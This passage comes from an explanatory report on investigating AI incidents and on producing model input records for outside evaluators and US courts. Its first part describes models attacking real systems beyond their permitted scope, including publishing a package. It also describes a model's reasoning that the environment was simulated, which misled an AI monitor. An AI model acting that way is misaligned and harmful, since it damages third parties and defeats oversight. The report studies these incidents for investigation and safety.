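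This is good evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system, but weaker evidence of bias, because the comparison changed several things at once. The false prompt gave the original model some reason to doubt those signs, and the separate copies didn't have that prompt. The copies also answered a direct question, while the original model's reasoning often didn't address the issue. A cleaner test would keep the prompt, ask the question in both cases, and remove only the model's earlier reasoning and actions.

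Replays with edited inputs provide stronger evidence about what would have stopped each model.

| Model | Change to the input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package attack | Added signs that the system was real | Reasoning that said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent of replays, but actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45 percent |
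| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | No replay uploaded the package by the original route, though 22 percent looked for a simulated way to do it |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the real site in 67 percent of replays, compared with 69 percent without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice from the site that access was not permitted | 23 percent, nearly all of which only read data |
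| Opus 4.7 | Added a message from the operator prohibiting access | 0 percent |

For Opus 4.7, making the site look more real had almost no effect, but whether the model had permission mattered a great deal. So a prompt that listed the permitted targets would probably have helped more than one that correctly described the internet connection. For Mythos 5, the false prompt explains less than Anthropic first thought. Strong hints changed what the model wrote but didn't stop its actions, and only an explicit statement reliably stopped them. But a prompt that wrongly rules out internet access makes hints easier to dismiss, so the testers' mistake is still part of the cause.

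The order of the input mattered too. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the input, but in 40 percent when three of the model's turns came after it. An investigator who knew only that the input contained the reminder couldn't tell which rate applied.

Editing an input can change a model's behavior regardless of what the edit says. In unedited replays from the point where the internal research model had stopped its attack, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. When the researchers started the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, every replay stopped. But a neutral opening also raised the rate, to 14 percent. Investigators should include a neutral edit as a control so that they don't attribute the whole change to the evidence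 they added.

Anthropic notes that these replays began partway through each run, after some of the harmful behaviour had already happened, and that simulated tool results couldn't perfectly reproduce the original environment. Other AI models graded most of the outputs. The company therefore trusts comparisons between versions more than the absolute rates.

### Gaps that a transcript can hide

Mythos 5's run lasted 1,881 actions, and the software compacted its input twice, at about actions 870 and 1,690. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the attack, the model acknowledged that they might up to 88 percent of the time. After the first compaction, the rate fell to nearly zero and stayed there while the model published the package. After the second, it rose to about 40 percent.

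The summaries may have caused these changes, so an investigator needs their exact text. At action 81, for example, the model's reasoning included the remark that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". That doubt is in the full transcript, but it may no longer have been in the model's input by action 1,400, when the model published the package.

The fourth incident shows why investigators also need records of the surrounding software. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's scaffolding prevented it from doing so. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run. Someone who read only the list of attacks would conclude that the model had never tried to stop.

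Anthropic nearly missed that incident. Its July search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set that also had internet access, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for outside investigators. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those found no further incidents of similar severity. A search's time window and list of sources deserve as much checking as the records.

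Investigators should also read the inputs and actions before the model's explanation of them. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly called the environment simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Such reasoning might persuade a human reader in the same way.

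Old inputs can also help test newer models. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its attack, it declined to proceed in about 23 percent of replays. Given the same input, its successor Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85 percent of replays and Claude Opus 5 declined in all of them. But Opus 5 almost never declined at the chosen point in the internal research model's run, so good results on one input aren't enough to show that a newer model is safe.

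### Who outside a company can read the records

Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can examine what that model received. In July, Anthropic said it couldn't publish the other transcripts yet because it had to protect the affected organisations. The public depends on outsiders with special access to examine those.

According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, says such investigators should be able to run all the models involved, obtain complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR that covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

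Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a broader arrangement, begun in October, that gives a METR team employee-like access. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators should examine the material and report their conclusions. Anthropic gave the six-person team company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

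These terms are much stronger than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review. Under the October terms, Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions.

Even redactions with a narrow purpose can remove most of the evidence. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.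 Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what that evidence contains.

OpenAI's agreements, announced in November, are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to find out whether models try to undermine their own oversight, including when OpenAI's staff use them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a review of the company's internal alignment tests.

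| Arrangement | Access | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review for METR | Anthropic's internal August risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Employee-like access for six people | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can disclose |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within set rules | OpenAI can redact and request delays; Apollo can explain publicly how its work was limited |
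| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing internal tests | OpenAI can redact and request delays |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of the promise. In an incident investigation, the agreed scope of access could be a bigger obstacle than redaction, because an assessor who can read only certain tests may never learn of a decisive input that came from somewhere else.

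None of these arrangements is designed to settle an individual customer's complaint. METR's access at Anthropic probably wouldn't help the insurer's customer, particularly if the insurer had zero data retention. When an embedded evaluator publishes a redacted account of an incident, it should at least state whether the redactions affect the input to a decisive call. The explanation may be complete without a victim's name, but readers couldn't judge the conclusion without the sentence specifying what the model was allowed to attack.

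## Producing input records in court

Unlike an evaluator's contract, a lawsuit can give an outsider a judge who can order a company to keep its records and hand them over. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*. The fullest example involving AI conversations is in New York, where the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Other news organisations and a group of authors have brought similar claims, and the court handles them together. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI copied their work to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces it.

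### When deletion has to stop

A party to a US lawsuit must preserve relevant records from the moment it can reasonably expect the suit, even if nobody has asked for them yet. If the insurer's customer sued in a US federal court, that duty would probably begin with the complaint in March. From then on, the insurer's normal deletion schedule would not excuse losing records of that claim.

The duty is harder to apply when any of several billion conversations might be relevant. In January 2025, the news organisations told the court that OpenAI was deleting ChatGPT logs and asked for an order to keep them all. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages discovery in the case, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would. Judge Wang's *Order* (2025) then directed the company to "preserve and segregate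 all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI objected in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the preservation order broke its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days, and that it rested on speculation that the chats might help the plaintiffs. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected these objections and, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings. That fairly answers the claim that users had no warning, though few users can have expected a newspaper's lawsuit to stop their chats from being deleted. The better argument for the order is that a court can later restrict access to preserved data but can't recover deleted data.

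The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI had stored nothing it could preserve for the zero-retention customers. A duty to preserve records doesn't require creating them, so a deployer that never logged its retrieved passages doesn't breach that duty by failing to produce them.

OpenAI's duty to indefinitely keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October, the company said it was still storing some user data from April to September, but no conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

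The order covered "output log data" and didn't mention system prompts, memories or search results. A preservation demand to the insurer should name those items, because an employee who reads "keep the chat logs" may save the conversations and let the search index expire.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The news organisations first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually agreed to 20 million. According to Anderson Kill's *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025), the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024. It came from consumer chats OpenAI had retained, so it couldn't include chats the company had already deleted.

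The sample has to be large because relevant conversations are rare. The plaintiffs and their expert estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations related to their work, which would be 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. With 200 relevant conversations, a random sample gives the true rate to within about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 1,200, the margin falls to about 6 percent.

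The two sides then disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over all 20 million conversations or only the relevant ones. Judge Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to hand over the full sample, with names and similar details removed. The judge found that this *de-identification*, together with an existing court order restricting use of the data, protected users well enough.

OpenAI (2025) asked Judge Stein to overturn the decision, making two main arguments. The first was that de-identification removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but leaves other private material, such as a medical history or a trading strategy. OpenAI noted that AOL released the search queries of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, and that two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

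OpenAI's second argument was that the plaintiffs could get what they needed with less intrusion. The company offered to search the sample for key terms and for runs of words that matched the plaintiffs' articles, and to hand over the matching conversations. For the remaining conversations, it would supply only statistics about what people used ChatGPT for.

Judge Wang refused to reconsider in early December, finding that even conversations that copied nothing were relevant because OpenAI's own defence relied on the many other ways people use ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026 as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

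That phrase is the legal test for overturning a magistrate judge's decision of this kind, so Judge Stein didn't have to decide whether the full sample was the best solution. OpenAI relied on a case in which an appeals court protected thousands of wiretapped phone calls. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026), Judge Stein distinguished those calls from chats that users voluntarily submitted to OpenAI. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* adds that Judge Wang did not have to explain why she rejected the search proposal, because she had explained why she wanted the whole sample.

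OpenAI's privacy argument seems stronger than this result suggests. A search would have missed some relevant chats, but by the plaintiffs' own figures, more than 99.99 percent of the people in the sample had written nothing related to the plaintiffs' work, and none of those people had a chance to object.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that the company complied, under controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

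### Did the logs contain what ChatGPT read?

OpenAI's logs probably don't include everything the model was shown. The news organisations had asked for logs "including user queries paired with responses", and OpenAI describes each conversation as a set of prompt-output pairs. For compressed conversations, it mentions a small amount of searchable extra data, such as the date. Its filing doesn't mention system prompts, stored memories, retrieved text or model versions. The files are confidential, so they may contain some of these items, but nobody seems to have argued over them.

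The omission could matter a lot to the plaintiffs, who also accuse OpenAI of retrieving their articles to ground ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT retrieved a 1,500-word investigation and summarised it in two sentences in its own words, the visible conversation would contain only those sentences and perhaps a link. A search for matching words would find nothing, and even someone who read the whole chat would need the retrieved text to tell whether the model had received the full article or only a headline.

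When the Times sued OpenAI, it attached Exhibit J, in which ChatGPT's answers copied Times articles. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026, OpenAI in turn asked the court to make the plaintiffs produce the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit. OpenAI accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to force the copying. If a prompt contained the first three paragraphs of an article and asked for the fourth, the answer would be weaker evidence of what ordinary readers get than if the prompt had only asked for the news.

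### Why the Times kept its own logs

The defendants, OpenAI and Microsoft, also asked the Times for every prompt and answer from ChatExplorer, a tool its staff use to send prompts to OpenAI's models through the API. Providing this tool makes the Times a deployer. In September 2025, Judge Wang's *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (2025) denied the request.

The main reason was that Times staff's use of OpenAI's models wasn't relevant to the copyright defence of *fair use*, which depends on what OpenAI did with the Times's articles. The Times also can't infringe its own copyright, so its employees' chats couldn't help show how other customers use ChatGPT.

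Cost was a second reason, which the judge gave in case the first was wrong. The Times had more than 80,000 log entries and said it would have to check each one for confidential legal advice and for journalists' sources. At a minute per entry, that comes to

80,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,333 hours

Two lawyers working 60 hours a week would need 11 weeks to read the log, and at $750 an hour they would cost about $1 million. The cost of reading a log has little to do with its file size, but the defendants had argued that the burden was minimal because the whole log would fit in a spreadsheet of less than two gigabytes.

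At the same rate, checking OpenAI's 20 million conversations would take about 333,000 hours and cost $250 million. OpenAI avoided that cost by using software to de-identify the chats, so no lawyer had to read each one. But this meant that a user who had pasted a letter from their lawyer into ChatGPT had nobody to claim confidentiality for them, while the Times could have claimed it for its own staff.

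OpenAI called the two decisions inconsistent because the court protected the Times's private chats but not those of people outside the case. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the Times won mainly because its logs were irrelevant, while the other logs were relevant. OpenAI's stronger argument is that people outside the case deserved at least as much care as a company that had chosen to sue.

The Times had also lost some of its own logs. Its lawyers ordered staff to preserve them, but the employee responsible thought the system kept them for a year. It deleted them after 90 days, and about five months of logs were lost. OpenAI has accused the Times of secretly deleting evidence, but the judge called the loss inadvertent and imposed no penalty because the logs were irrelevant. The insurer could easily make the same mistake. After ordering a hold, someone should look up the deletion setting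 on each store and check a week later that the oldest record is still there.

### The request for sanctions

On 9 July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled the evidence. In their joint filing, the News Plaintiffs (2026) make four main accusations about the logs:

- OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and some deletions continued after the May 2025 order.
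- It replaced millions of the conversations that the plaintiffs had selected for the sample.
- It removed so much text from the 20 million that they became "unusable".
- It claimed for two years that it couldn't search its logs and training data for the plaintiffs' work, although it had already done so.

The court has not ruled on these allegations. The last one relies on an OpenAI employee's testimony from April 2026, but the key answers are blacked out in the public copy of the filing, so outsiders can't check whether they support the allegation.

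Compression normally preserves data. OpenAI says it compresses old chats because of their volume, and that it must unpack every one before it can search them for a phrase. According to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*, the publishers had earlier complained that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs on 24 occasions after the suit began. They now add that OpenAI had other logs that were already searchable and de-identified. If so, the plaintiffs accepted a sample of 20 million because of a technical obstacle that OpenAI could have avoided.

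The alleged replacements could damage the evidence more than their number suggests. A random sample supports conclusions about all conversations only if the missing ones resemble the rest. If OpenAI replaced two million chats, and the originals were more likely to contain news articles, the estimate would be too low no matter how many chats remained.

The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" use of their work. They also want the jury told about this and their legal costs paid. Under US rules, when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records and nobody can replace them, a judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can take the harsher step of telling jurors that they may or must assume the lost records were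 unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. The plaintiffs also rely on rules about disobeying court orders, which don't require that finding.

The San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has presented its limits on sharing logs as a way to protect users' privacy. Privacy could justify removing names or resisting a search, but not telling a court that a search was impossible if the company had already run one.

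Judge Wang told the two sides to propose a timetable for further written arguments by 17 July, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). She doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

### Unsealing the Tumbler Ridge conversations

Records one side gives the other usually stay private. But once someone files them with the court, the public has a presumptive right to see them, and a party that wants them *sealed*, or kept secret, has to justify it.

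Producing input records became the issue in the lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight victims and injured 27 people in February 2026. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), victims, their families and the province's government are suing OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT engaged with the attacker's violent fantasies. OpenAI had banned one of the attacker's accounts in June 2025, but a second stayed active.

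On 3 December 2026, District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret and ordered their release on 8 December. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given no specific and compelling reason for secrecy, and that a blanket request was particularly inappropriate because the media had already described many of the messages. At the plaintiffs' request, practical guidance on attacks, weapons or explosives will stay sealed, along with some identifying details.

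According to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026), the judge also rejected the argument that the Stored Communications Act applied to the attacker's accounts. This federal law restricts when certain companies may disclose the contents of customers' communications.

US courts have generally held that where the Act applies, parties to a civil lawsuit can't subpoena the contents of messages from the company that stores them and have to ask the account holder instead. If the Act covered chatbots, a family might have no one to ask when the account holder was dead. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so OpenAI or another company could raise the argument again.

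Press reports describe the records as conversations and don't mention system prompts, memories or other hidden input. Yet Judge Corley considered ChatGPT's response to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health difficulties to be a central issue. A transcript can show when she wrote that, but not whether the statement was still in the model's input weeks later, after a new chat or a shortened history. If it was, the model responded badly despite the warning. If it wasn't, the plaintiffs might have a better case against the software that dropped it.

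### Families who want the complete record

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he died by suicide at 16, and their complaint quotes ChatGPT conversations they had found on his phone. OpenAI replied in November that the complaint quoted selectively, and it filed the transcripts with the court under seal.

Both sides therefore had the visible conversation, and their argument over context was about which parts to read. But to explain a particular reply, an expert would also need the system prompt, the model version and any stored memories from the date of that reply.

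The estate of Suzanne Adams lacked even the complete visible conversation. Adams's son killed her and then himself in August 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, parts of which he had posted online as videos. The estate had never had access to his account, and when it sued that December, it complained that OpenAI had declined to provide the full chat history.

| Records | What the parties or press describe | System prompts, memories, retrieved text or model versions? |
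|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 million logs | De-identified prompts and outputs | None mentioned in OpenAI's objections |
| The Times's ChatExplorer logs, not produced | Employees' prompts and the answers | None mentioned in the ruling |
| Tumbler Ridge | The attacker's conversations with ChatGPT | None mentioned in press reports |
| Raine | Chats from the phone, and transcripts under seal | The sealed files are not public |
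| Adams | Excerpts in online videos; the estate wanted the full history | Not in what the estate had |

Police often have even less. TechSpot notes that they may find chats by searching a suspect's phone, but a phone normally holds only what the app displayed. Requests to OpenAI are growing, and it disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

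A lawyer who wants the model's input has to ask for it explicitly. For the missed deadline, the customer's lawyer could ask the insurer for:

- the exact requests sent to Anthropic for conversation c-2291, including images, system prompt, emails and tool results
- the full responses, with the model's name and token counts
- the search log, and the settings in force that day
- any hashes that the insurer had sent to outsiders, with their dates

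The request covers two calls, so a first privacy check would take two minutes on Judge Wang's estimate of a minute per entry. Even a careful check should take only a few hours, so the insurer would struggle to argue that the request is disproportionate. The insurer could ask the court to let only the customer's lawyers and experts see its fraud rules, and it could redact mentions of the neighbour's illness. Anthropic isn't a party to the dispute, so the lawyer would need a separate subpoena for its records.

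### Proving that a record is authentic

Before a jury can consider a record, the side presenting it has to *authenticate* it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, this means giving enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what that side claims. The standard is low. The opponent can still argue that the record is false, and the jury decides whether it is.

The employee could support a screenshot by testifying, "This is the answer I saw on 3 December." That might be enough, but a screenshot is easy to fake because anyone can edit a web page's text in their browser before taking it. A matching copy from the insurer's server would be much better evidence. The rules' drafters have considered a special procedure for suspected AI fakes, but held it back when they published other proposals in 2025.

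Records that software creates can come in through evidence about the process. Someone describes how the system works and shows that it produces an accurate result. Since 2017, two further rules have let a qualified person do this in a written certificate instead of coming to court:

- Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, such as a gateway's log.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The usual method is to show that the copy and the original have the same hash.

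The other side must get notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. If it objects, the person who signed the certificate may still have to testify.

For an AI log, the "accurate result" is an accurate recording of what passed through the gateway. The certificate doesn't establish that the model's answer was correct. If Claude gave the wrong deadline, the log of that answer would still be accurate.

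The rule against *hearsay* can also keep out an authenticated record. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement that a person made outside court, offered to prove that the statement is true. The customer's letter might be hearsay if the lawyer offers it to prove that 5 December was the real deadline, but it isn't hearsay if the lawyer offers it only to show that Claude received a page with that date on it. Courts have mostly treated a machine's own output as outside the rule, because a machine is not a person.

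### Proposed Rule 707

Suppose the insurer wants to use its replays of the decisive call to show that the wrong date came from the claims database. An expert presenting this result would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires that the evidence help the jury, rest on sufficient facts and come from reliable methods, reliably applied. If the insurer instead submitted the table of results with a certificate and no expert, perhaps no one would have to show that the method was sound.

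Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the Rule 702 tests to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if those tests would apply to the same testimony from a human witness. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal courts' rule-makers published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026.

The rule is not in force. Several committees and the Supreme Court must approve changes to the evidence rules, which then go through a waiting period in Congress. If the rule gets through every stage, it could take effect on 1 December 2027 at the earliest.

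The main argument for the rule is that a lawyer shouldn't be able to avoid questions about reliability by replacing an expert with a program. Some critics reply that judges can already exclude unreliable evidence. Others fear that the rule would encourage lawyers to present AI output without an expert, because they would know how to get it admitted. The second objection seems more serious, because no one can cross-examine a program. But a party would find it hard to prove that a complicated system is reliable without calling a witness who understands it.

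The proposal would probably not affect most chat records. The customer's lawyer would offer Claude's answer to show that the insurer received a wrong date, not to persuade the jury that the date was right. The rule would matter much more if someone asked an AI system to examine the scan of page three and offered its answer as proof that the date is legible. The court would then need to know which image the system had received and at what size. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether the inputs were good enough to produce a valid output.

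### What a custodian could truthfully certify

The person who signs a certificate, often called the *custodian*, should certify only what the system can show. If the insurer kept nothing but the chat transcript, its custodian could truthfully write something like this:

> On 10 June I exported conversation c-2291 from our chat database. The attached file contains every message the database held for that conversation on that date, with the times the database recorded. I computed the file's hash after the export.

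This proves little about December, because someone could have edited the database before June, and a hash computed after the export would match the edited version. The certificate also doesn't cover the emails, the system prompt or the claims lookup.

With the fuller record from the gateway, the custodian could go much further:

> Our gateway saves each request before sending it. Record r-88213 is the request it sent to Anthropic on 3 December at 09:14:07 UTC, with four page images, two emails and one database result. The response identified the model as Claude Opus 5.5. The record's hash matches the one our auditor received that evening. We do not hold any text that Anthropic added.

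The last sentence protects the custodian. Without it, a lawyer who found that Anthropic adds its own wording for tools could use the omission to attack the whole certificate.

| Statement | Transcript only | Full record from the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| "The employee asked this question" | Yes, if the database links the message to the employee's login | Yes, if the record links the request to that login |
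| "All four pages went to Anthropic" | No | Yes |
| "Nobody has altered this since December" | Only with a hash held outside since then | Only with a hash held outside since then |
| "Claude Opus 5.5 answered" | Only if the transcript stores the name | The response gave that name; the exact version may be unknown |
| "This is everything the model read" | No | No |

To support the last statement, the insurer would need evidence from Anthropic, whose custodian would have to certify what arrived, what the servers changed and what entered the model. An organisation that runs an open-weight model and stores the final tokens and image data could make that statement itself.
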